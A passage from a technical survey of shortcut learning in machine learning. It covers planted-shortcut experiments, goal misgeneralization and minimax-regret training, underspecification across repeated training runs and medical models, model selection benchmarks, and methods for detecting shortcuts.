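| Two layers, one attention head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

In the largest network, the success rate rose from 0% to 77% as the shortcut became more reliable. A ratio of 0.50 is the chance level for two labels, so the shortcut carries no information there. The networks that failed at 0.50 had failed to learn the rule for the sum, not learned the shortcut instead. Chou and Hoang inspected their attention heads and found no strong mechanism for picking out the largest number. The rule is hard to learn in stages, because any four of the five numbers give practically no information about whether the total is odd or even. A partly reliable shortcut may have helped the network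 begin learning.

Chou and Hoang propose a more specific explanation. When the shortcut fits 90% of the training examples, the network soon learns it, and those examples then produce little gradient. The remaining 10% dominate training and push the network towards the true rule. In the largest network, examples that contradicted the shortcut ended up with gradients about 17 times as large as those of the other examples. In the smallest network, which never stopped relying on the shortcut, they were still about 9 times as large, so larger gradients from the minority are not enough to make a network abandon the shortcut. The evidence is also only correlational, because the experimenters did not alter the gradients to see whether the outcome changed.

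A version with three labels supports the idea that whether the shortcut's accuracy differs from chance matters more than whether it is above or below chance. The label was the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder when the first number in the list is divided by 3, which matches the label a third of the time by chance. No two-layer network succeeded at a ratio of 0.33. Between 80% and 93% of runs succeeded at 0.50 and at 0.15, where the shortcut is usually wrong.

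The effect depends on the task. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the largest network succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio, including 0.50. On a harder three-label task, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network. Success was sometimes temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the largest network succeeded at a ratio of 0.90, but 15 of them later fell back almost to the level of the shortcut.

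The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a weaker correlation is always safer, though it does not show that strong shortcuts are usually harmless. Weakening the correlation makes the shortcut less rewarding, but it can also make the true rule harder to find. For the smallest network, a weaker correlation was safer. The successes at 0.90 also depended on about 1,600 training lists that contradicted the shortcut. At a ratio of 1, the shortcut would fit the training data as well as the true rule.

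### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions instead of giving it labelled examples. The counterpart of a shortcut here is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not elsewhere. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the proxy goal. For example, a simulated mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the top-left corner may run skilfully to that corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

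Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examine how rare the revealing situations can be before training fails. They call each situation, such as one maze layout, a level. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$, the agent's rule for choosing actions, can expect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, with later rewards counting for less. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal:

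$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than $C$ below the maximum. A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

Standard training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, and that training finds some policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha\leq\epsilon$, that policy can be one that always pursues the proxy goal, because such a policy loses reward only on distinguishing levels, and at most 1 on each. It then fails wherever distinguishing levels are common. As with the switching rule of Rosenfeld and colleagues, its mistakes are too rare in training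 to rule it out, and the theorem again proves only that such a policy exists.

The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every level. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every level, however rare that level was in the original mix of levels.

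Beyond the original training data, this guarantee requires an adversary that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them. For a classifier, this would be like having correctly labelled photographs of cows in any setting.

The experiments use three mouse mazes on a 15-by-15 grid. In one, the proxy goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually is, and in another, it is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese. The third has keys and chests, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

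The experimenters compared domain randomization, which samples levels from the fixed mix, with two methods that prioritize levels with high regret. Prioritized level replay stores sampled levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward in a level. For this estimate, they used either the highest reward the agent had achieved there or the exact value, computed by solving the maze.

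Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still did well on non-distinguishing levels and were good at reaching the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they had learned to navigate.

The regret-based methods generally worked even when distinguishing levels were much rarer. In the corner maze, all of them worked at a share of 1%, and some below that. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Prioritized replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall, but in the key maze, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. When there are few chests, an agent seldom earns a high reward by chance, so its best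 reward so far is a poor estimate of the highest achievable reward, and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

In these main experiments, the edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. The missing information then came from the editing procedure, which the experimenters had designed.

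### What planted shortcuts leave unknown

Experimenters who plant a shortcut know which examples contradict it, and they can use that knowledge to tune a method as well as to test it. When Puli and colleagues used shortcut labels to choose the training settings on the photographs of faces, ERM's accuracy on the worst group was 72.8%. Without those labels it was 57.5%, and the accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 75.2% to 53.3%. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that seem, from a first model's behaviour, to contradict a shortcut. It needs no shortcut labels for training, but its higher accuracy depended on having them for validation. Results on a known shortcut can therefore overstate how well a method would handle an unknown one.

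The failure may also come from a feature other than the planted one. Nagarajan and colleagues took a set of cat and dog photographs and tinted most of them blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tested a ResNet on all-green photographs, its accuracy fell by 20%. They traced this to a correlation between the animal and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which is not visible in the pictures. Checking only the correlation between tint and animal would not have revealed the problem.

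Planted shortcuts also cannot show how common harmful ones are in ordinary data. The experimenters chose how reliable each shortcut was, how large it was and how many examples contradicted it, and all three choices affect the result. The transformers' 77% success rate, for instance, is specific to one network, one arithmetic task and a 10% minority, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a network trained on hospital scans would recover from an unnoticed shortcut.

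Searches for high regret have a similar limit, because an adversary can vary only what its designers made variable. If the cheese is the only yellow object in every maze, moving it cannot show whether the mouse is looking for cheese or for something yellow.

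## Repeated training runs and deployed systems

Experiments with planted shortcuts can't show whether ordinary datasets allow different classifiers to score equally well. One way to find out is to train the same network many times on an ordinary dataset, changing only the random choices, and compare the copies. If the copies score equally on held-out data (new examples from the training distribution) but behave differently on other data, then the training data did not determine which rule the network would learn.

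### One hundred copies of a language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran this experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same sentence pairs, from the MNLI dataset. They differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

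MNLI contains an unintentional shortcut. When all the words in one sentence also appear in another, the first sentence usually follows from the second. A network that relied on this shortcut would wrongly infer from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. A separate test set, HANS, contains many such misleading pairs, on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test | Lowest of 100 copies | Mean | Highest |
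|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| All misleading word-overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |

On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the held-out pairs. Their scores on the pairs where they disagreed would also be nearly equal, so comparing those scores would not show which copy relied less on word overlap.

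Nearly all of the 100 copies, which scored about the same on MNLI, rely on the shortcut to some degree. Even the best copy was right on only 55% of the misleading pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that a network without the shortcut would also score about 84%. Such a network might score higher, because the held-out pairs that all 100 copies got wrong include some with high word overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

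*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same networks. The copies that did well on the misleading pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the training loss, with higher loss in between. Training moves a network towards lower loss, so a copy that did badly on these pairs would probably stay in its basin if training continued.

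### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with equally good held-out scores.

They illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Data from those weeks determine only this difference, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.5$ per day with $D=5$ days and $\beta=0.4$ per day with $D=10$ days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But at the peak, about 23% of the population is infected in the first case and about 40% in the second. A fitting program's forecast depends on its starting value of $D$.

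D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the shortcut carries information that the intended features lack. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs would use the ink. In Colored MNIST, colour likewise carries information about the label that the digit's shape lacks. A structural failure should recur in every trained copy of a model, while the effects of underspecification vary between copies.

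To look for such variation in image recognition, they trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, but two copies disagreed on an average of 51% of the photographs, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because the copies misclassified about three quarters of the ObjectNet photographs, and two copies that misclassify the same photograph can give it different wrong labels.

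These results show that the data did not determine the networks' behaviour, but a network can be sensitive to pixelation without using a shortcut. Changing the random seed also explores only some of the possible solutions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes training several networks at the same time, with a penalty for relying on the same features. This produced three models for answering questions about photographs. They gave the same answers on most training and validation data but used different visual clues.

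### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same test to medical models designed for real use, including one that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies of this model on images from the United States and India, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but sample size alone was unlikely to explain the difference ($p=0.007$).

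Two of the copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. Someone choosing between them by their results on the familiar cameras would have had no warning of the difference. The experiment does not identify the image features responsible, so it does not show that a particular shortcut caused the difference.

The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, but sampling noise could easily explain this for three of the four types tested. For the fourth, the $p$-value was 0.03, which is not very convincing after four comparisons.

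A model for predicting acute kidney injury gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using three network designs with five random seeds each, on hospital records from a US Department of Veterans Affairs dataset covering 703,782 patients. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

The suspected shortcut was the timing and selection of blood tests. Most patients have a routine set of tests in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra, smaller sets at other times. The pattern of tests therefore helps predict kidney injury, but it depends partly on staffing and ward routines, which can differ between hospitals. The researchers shifted the recorded times and, in a second version, also removed tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury.

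Scores fell and varied more, especially when the researchers made both changes. Two models with the same design but different random seeds were affected by very different amounts, and most of the decisions that changed in one model were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps scored just as well on held-out records. The models therefore did not need the time stamps to score as well as they did, as in the proofs where a classifier that uses the shortcut scores the same as one that ignores it.

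The comparison with the proofs is not exact. The version without time stamps could still use other signs of hospital routine, such as which tests the doctors ordered. Kidney function also varies over the day, so the time is not a pure shortcut. And the researchers edited existing records instead of testing at another hospital, so the experiment shows what the models depended on but not how much accuracy they would lose elsewhere.

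### Choosing a model by its training score

Training scores can't distinguish between models that score equally, and where the shortcut raises scores, the model that uses it scores higher. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much held-out scores help to distinguish models, using another 100 copies of BERT made from five pretrained networks. The rank correlation between a copy's held-out score on MNLI and its score on HANS was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. For two tests with spelling errors, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.43. A copy's held-out score therefore gave some indication of its robustness to misspelling, but almost none of its reliance on word overlap.

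Small differences in held-out scores between training runs can be mostly noise, even for predicting performance on the same distribution. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs in which the smaller standard version of BERT was trained to recognize paraphrases. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but on an unlimited test set it was estimated to be only 0.21 points. By that estimate, about 7% of the variance reflected real differences between the runs. The top 15% of runs by validation score did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger version of BERT, whose training was less stable, most of the variation reflected real differences between runs, so validation scores could help identify bad ones.

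Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined the choice of model across environments. Their test suite, DomainBed, compared ERM with eight methods designed for new environments, on seven image datasets. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of training settings and chose a winner in three ways:

- By accuracy on held-out data from all the training environments.
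- By leaving out each training environment in turn, training on the others, and averaging the accuracy on the ones left out.
- By accuracy on labelled data from the test environment. They call this an oracle and do not regard it as a valid way to compare methods.

Including repetitions, the study required 45,900 trained networks. The table shows accuracy in the test environment, averaged over experiments that each held out a different environment.

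| Data | Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen by leaving one out | Chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| Wildlife cameras | ERM | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| Wildlife cameras | IRM | 47.9% | 44.0% | 50.9% |
| Average of all seven datasets | ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Average of all seven datasets | IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

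On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when the experimenters chose its settings on the test environment. On the wildlife photographs, choosing ERM's settings on the test environment instead of the training environments raised its accuracy by 5.5 points. The candidates therefore included better ERM models that selection on the training environments did not find. With settings chosen on the training environments, the best and worst of the nine methods differed by only 3.2 points.

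Leaving one environment out did worse on average, although it sounds like a better imitation of deployment. Colored MNIST has only three environments, so after setting one aside for the final test and leaving out another, the learner trains on just one, and IRM has no second environment to compare. Leaving one out also assumes that the environments are draws from a common population, which is doubtful when one of them reverses the shortcut.

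Under each of the three ways of choosing settings, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings, and that every such rule depends on assumptions about the new environment. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also tests the use of a separate validation environment. In some experiments, the shortcut correlation in this environment lies between those in the training and test environments. A validation environment like this could help choose between models that perform equally well in the training environments, but it requires data from outside them.

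*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation. It also notes that methods can do well on synthetic tasks and still lose substantial accuracy under natural shifts.

### When accuracies rise together

Two papers from 2025 challenge the view that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Many researchers have cited a pattern called accuracy on the line as evidence for that view. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on new distributions.

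A small Gaussian model shows how the pattern can arise even when every gain in accuracy comes from a shortcut. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The invariant feature has mean $y$, the shortcut has mean $\mu_e y$, and both have variance 1. A classifier adds $w$ times the shortcut to the invariant feature and predicts the sign of the sum. In training, $\mu_e=1$.

| Shortcut weight $w$ | Training accuracy | New site, $\mu_e=0.8$ | New site, $\mu_e=0$ | New site, $\mu_e=-0.5$ |
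|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 63.8% |

At the first new site, the shortcut is slightly weaker than in training, but the classifiers rank as they did in training, so a test there would still favour the one that relies on the shortcut most. At the other two sites, where the shortcut is useless or reversed, the ranking is the opposite. Good results at one new site are therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, since the shortcut may still work there.

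Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many popular benchmarks resemble the first site. Their test data lack harmful changes in shortcut correlations, so the benchmarks don't measure robustness to shortcuts. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), a benchmark does measure it if the shortcut correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the test data. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies.

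This is a good reason not to use the other benchmarks to compare methods for removing shortcuts, but it doesn't establish that harmful shifts are common. If researchers set aside every benchmark on which the accuracies rise together, the rest will contain harmful shifts because of that selection. Only data from hospitals or camera sites can show how often such places differ in that way.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds harmful shifts within existing benchmarks. Suppose the shortcut still works on 80% of the photographs in a test set and misleads on the rest. One model scores 90% on the first group and 60% on the second, or 84% overall. Another scores 96% and 45%, or 85.8% overall, so it looks better on the whole test set even though it is much worse where the shortcut misleads.

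The OODSelect method searches a test set for groups of examples on which the usual pattern breaks down. In widely used benchmarks, it found large groups with a recognizable common theme on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions did worse. Such a search could also pick out examples that are simply hard, so the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, according to MIT LIDS's *Why It's Critical to Move Beyond Overly Aggregated Machine-Learning Metrics*. A search through enough examples will also find some that fit almost any pattern by chance, so a group is convincing only if the reversal also appears in models that the search did not use.

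Shortcuts also make it harder to predict a model's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled data, for instance from the model's confidence or from how often models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that such methods fail on datasets where a strong shortcut correlation defines the subgroups. On image categories without such a correlation, five methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This suggests that shortcuts cause the failures, but the datasets may also differ in other ways.

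### Robots that ignore instructions

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three generalist policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All three had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. When told in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection, the policies consistently moved to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another part.

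Laboratories recorded the parts of the collection separately, each with its own scenery, camera positions and tasks. The scenery therefore indicates which part an episode comes from, which narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues measure this link with normalized mutual information, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the information two quantities share with the total information in each. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they derive

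$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, $C=0$ and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, $C=8$ and the value falls to one third.

More variety within each dataset makes the shortcut a smaller part of what the policy has to learn. But the viewpoint still identifies exactly which dataset an episode comes from, so the shared information stays at one bit. Removing the link requires datasets that overlap. Variety can even reduce performance. In a simulated experiment, raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 while giving each task its own viewpoint reduced one policy's success on new combinations to zero.

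To test overlap on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data by pairing each of two camera viewpoints with a different instruction. When they swapped the pairs, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials, and its shortcut score was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints. Success on the swapped pairs rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to zero, although the new recordings did not include those pairs. Each viewpoint now occurred with two instructions, so a policy that ignored the instruction could no longer fit the training data.

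The robot experiment confirms that separated datasets can produce this kind of failure. It doesn't identify what the three policies trained on the large collection were responding to, and Xing and colleagues say their analysis does not pinpoint the specific correlations.

### Explaining a drop at a new site

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the cause may be a shortcut, poorer images, more difficult patients or different labelling standards. Research on medical scans shows how hard these causes are to separate. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline organs and other structures, then tested them on scans unlike those used in training. They scored the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines from 0 to 100. With ordinary training, the networks scored 83.0 on prostate scans from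 new sites, but 57.4 and 24.6 on two datasets where the type of scan changed.

Part of the difference could come from the anatomy, since each dataset shows different structures. Diaz and colleagues attribute failures under such shifts to reliance on image brightness, which can relate to the anatomy differently in different types of scan. But training on features chosen for their stability, instead of on the image, worked no better than ordinary training on the image with extensive augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The stable features presumably leave out information that the task requires, so a model can avoid a shortcut and still perform poorly.

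A controlled change can separate these explanations better than a comparison between sites. In the kidney study, the researchers changed the recorded times and kept the same patients and diagnoses, so differences in patients or labels could not explain the altered predictions. But they could make that change only because they already suspected that the timing mattered.

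## Tests of shortcut detectors and the extra information they use

Some detection methods look for shortcuts that nobody suspects, and others make it easier to check a suspected shortcut like the one in the kidney study. Many find shortcuts, but they all use something besides performance on the training environments, such as extra labels, a person's knowledge or an assumption about how shortcuts behave.

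Two classifiers from the proofs are useful test cases for these methods. The half-weight rule gives the invariant bit a weight of 1 and the shortcut bit a weight of ½, and classifies every training input correctly. The switching rule uses the background only when it looks unlike all the training sites. A method that misses both can still be worth using, because ordinary training often produces cruder failures.

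### Treating what a network learns first as the shortcut

Networks often learn a shortcut first, and some methods exploit this. Just Train Twice stops training its first model early, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first gets wrong. Learning from Failure trains two networks together, biasing one towards easy features and focusing training of the other on examples that are hard for the first.

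The first model in such methods has to stop training at the right moment, because it eventually memorizes the examples that contradict the shortcut. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the photographs of land birds and water birds, where accuracy on the worst group was 79% with the best stopping point and 68% without early stopping. Developers usually find the stopping point with validation photographs whose backgrounds people have labelled. Just Train Twice reached 86.7% on the worst group with those labels and 71.2% without them. Pezeshki and colleagues object that anyone who has the labels could use them directly to retrain a network's last layer, which already works very well.

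Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tuned the same two methods using only validation data from the training distribution. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, except for the tissue slides (accuracy at a new hospital) and the satellite images (accuracy on the worst region in later years).

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Generative classifier |
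|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, land or water | 32.2% | 28.9% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Faces, hair colour | 50.5% | 34.0% | 42.1% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.0% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Comments, toxic or not | 53.3% | 49.4% | 55.6% | 61.4% |

Without labels for the shortcut, neither method reliably improves on ERM. The generative classifier does best on all five datasets, but it does not detect shortcuts. It learns what the inputs in each class look like and picks the class that makes a new input most probable, so it can't stop learning once it has found the shortcut. On the birds, it also reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, against 88.8% for ERM, so choosing between them by that accuracy would have picked the generative classifier. But if every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, a generative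 classifier would learn grass as part of what a cow photograph looks like.

Methods that look for a model's training errors would not expose the half-weight rule, which makes none. Almost all of the switching rule's errors are ones the ideal rule also makes. Reweighting could still prevent training from producing the half-weight rule. In Li's two-bit model with a perfect invariant bit, the shortcut gets no weight once the two bits agree in exactly half of the reweighted data. The bits reach this balance only if the first model followed the shortcut, for instance because the shortcut feature was larger.

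These methods also assume that easily learned features should be suspected as shortcuts. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind the information bottleneck, which selects the simplest representation that fits the data.

### Inferring environments from pooled data

Pezeshki and colleagues propose cross-risk minimization (XRM), which needs neither a stopping point nor labels for the shortcut. XRM trains two copies of a network, each on a different random half of the data, so every example is new to one of the copies. When that copy confidently misclassifies an example, XRM may replace the example's label with that copy's prediction. With two classes and a confidence of $p$, it does so with probability $2p-1$, so a mistake made with 95% confidence changes the label 90% of the time. The copies reinforce each other's errors and rely more and more on the shortcut. XRM then puts an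 example in one environment if either copy gets its original label wrong, and in another if both get it right.

Pezeshki and colleagues used these environments for distributionally robust optimization on four standard datasets of images and text. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.5% for environments labelled by people and 58.9% for Just Train Twice without such labels. In CIFAR-10, which has no environment labels, XRM separated planes against blue skies, and deer in green landscapes, from less typical pictures of each. A person still had to look at the two groups to see that they differed in background.

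XRM assumes that the shortcut is the easier feature to learn. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that a method which sees only pooled data needs some assumption of this kind. They compare two datasets of coloured digits. The first is Colored MNIST, where shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment. In the second, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

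If someone pools equal amounts of data from the two environments, the pooled data have the same distribution in both worlds. For example, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images in either world. The learner should keep shape in the first world and colour in the second, but even unlimited pooled data can't show which world it is in. They prove in general that for any pooled distribution containing a shortcut, a different process could have generated the same distribution with different invariant features.

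Lin and colleagues then trained networks on images from both worlds and tested them with the shortcut reversed. EIIL, an earlier method, infers environments from a first model's errors.

| Method | Needs environment labels? | Accuracy when shape is invariant | Accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
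| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well in both worlds, because only it had the environment labels. When Pezeshki and colleagues repeated the comparison, XRM reached 71% and ERM 37% when shape was invariant, but XRM reached 57% and ERM 85% when colour was invariant. They acknowledge that a developer can't tell from the training data which of the two methods to use.

Lin and colleagues propose replacing the missing environment labels with a side variable, such as the time or place of each photograph. Their method looks for the split along this variable that makes a representation look least stable, and then for a representation that stays stable even under the worst such split. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the method succeeds if two conditions hold and fails if either does not. First, the side variable must carry no further information about the label once the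 invariant features are known. Second, for every shortcut feature, some split along the side variable must change the feature's relation to the label.

The first condition rules out splits that depend on the individual examples and their labels. Otherwise, a learner could put all the images whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other, which would make shape look unstable too.

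One experiment tested smile recognition on photographs in which gender predicted smiling. ERM's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%. The new method did no better than ERM when given one extra variable, such as whether the person looked young. With seven variables it reached 67.3%, below the 75.0% that IRM achieved with gender labels.

None of this would expose the half-weight rule, since it ties with the ideal rule even when the environment labels are correct. The switching rule agrees with the ideal rule on almost every training example, so the two would also look alike in any large group of those examples.

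### Reading internal representations

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) analyzes the internal representation of a trained network. It starts from examples of different classes that the network assigns to the same class, such as water birds and the land birds it mistakes for them. The features these examples share in the representation probably don't come from the bird itself. The method searches for a few directions in the representation that are enough by themselves to produce the shared prediction, then retrains the last layer so that those directions no longer predict the class.

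On chest X-rays, where the groups differ in race and gender, this raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 75.0%. A simpler way of retraining the last layer on the same data reached 72.7%. Both methods used labelled examples that the network had not seen in training. When Zheng and colleagues instead used bird photographs from the training set, accuracy barely improved, because the network already classified most of them correctly.

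These figures measure accuracy after retraining, not whether the method found the right directions. Zheng and colleagues report that retraining also helped when they chose the directions at random, so the gain in accuracy is only weak evidence that the method found the right ones.

The half-weight rule's scores are closer to the boundary when the two bits disagree. A probe that compared confident and unconfident examples could detect this difference, though it might misclassify the unconfident ones as difficult photographs. ShortcutProbe could miss the unconfident examples because it selects the most confident ones for its search. The switching rule's scores show no such difference on familiar inputs, because the rule doesn't use the background there.

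### Editing the suspected feature

A controlled change like the one in the kidney study is a more direct test, but it is hard to make when the suspected shortcut is something like a pacemaker in an X-ray. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) remove the pacemaker with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. A separate classifier trained to recognize pacemakers guides the model towards an image without one, and a mask confines the changes to a small area.

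They tested this on networks they had trained to diagnose an enlarged heart. In three training sets, 100%, 75% and 50% of the images with the condition also showed a pacemaker, and the last set was balanced. The edits changed the networks' predicted probabilities by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12, respectively. Edits therefore seem to disturb predictions even when the pacemaker is no use as a shortcut, as in the balanced set, so only the change beyond 0.12 is evidence of a shortcut. The direction of the change is more informative. Removing the pacemaker from images that originally showed one lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.40 in the first network and 0.14 in the second, and raised it by 0.01 in the third.

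The method is less sensitive in other cases, such as skin lesions, where the suspected shortcut was a ruler in the photograph. The average changes there were 0.19, 0.10 and 0.09, so the 75% set barely differed from the balanced one.

This test doesn't require a diagnosis for each new image, but someone has to name the suspected shortcut and label enough images to train the guiding classifier. The image generator may also have learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts, so removing one could alter the other. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by training the guiding classifier only on patients with the disease.

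Editing would expose the half-weight rule to an observer who looked at scores, because changing the shortcut bit from 0 to 1 raises the rule's score by 0.5 without changing the predicted class, while the ideal rule's score stays the same. Editing would expose the switching rule only if the new background were unfamiliar. In the earlier example with 1,000 shortcut features, the background would typically have to come from a place more than about 22 units from every training site's average. A generator trained on the available photographs would probably produce familiar backgrounds, on which the rule behaves perfectly.

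### Naming concepts and asking a person

Other audits look for shortcuts that no one has named in advance. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) train a network to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They rank the numbers by how well they predict the label, then vary one number at a time and show a person how the reconstruction changes. In all six datasets they tried, a shortcut was among the top three numbers. One shortcut was new to the researchers, who found that poor-quality lemons tended to be photographed close up.

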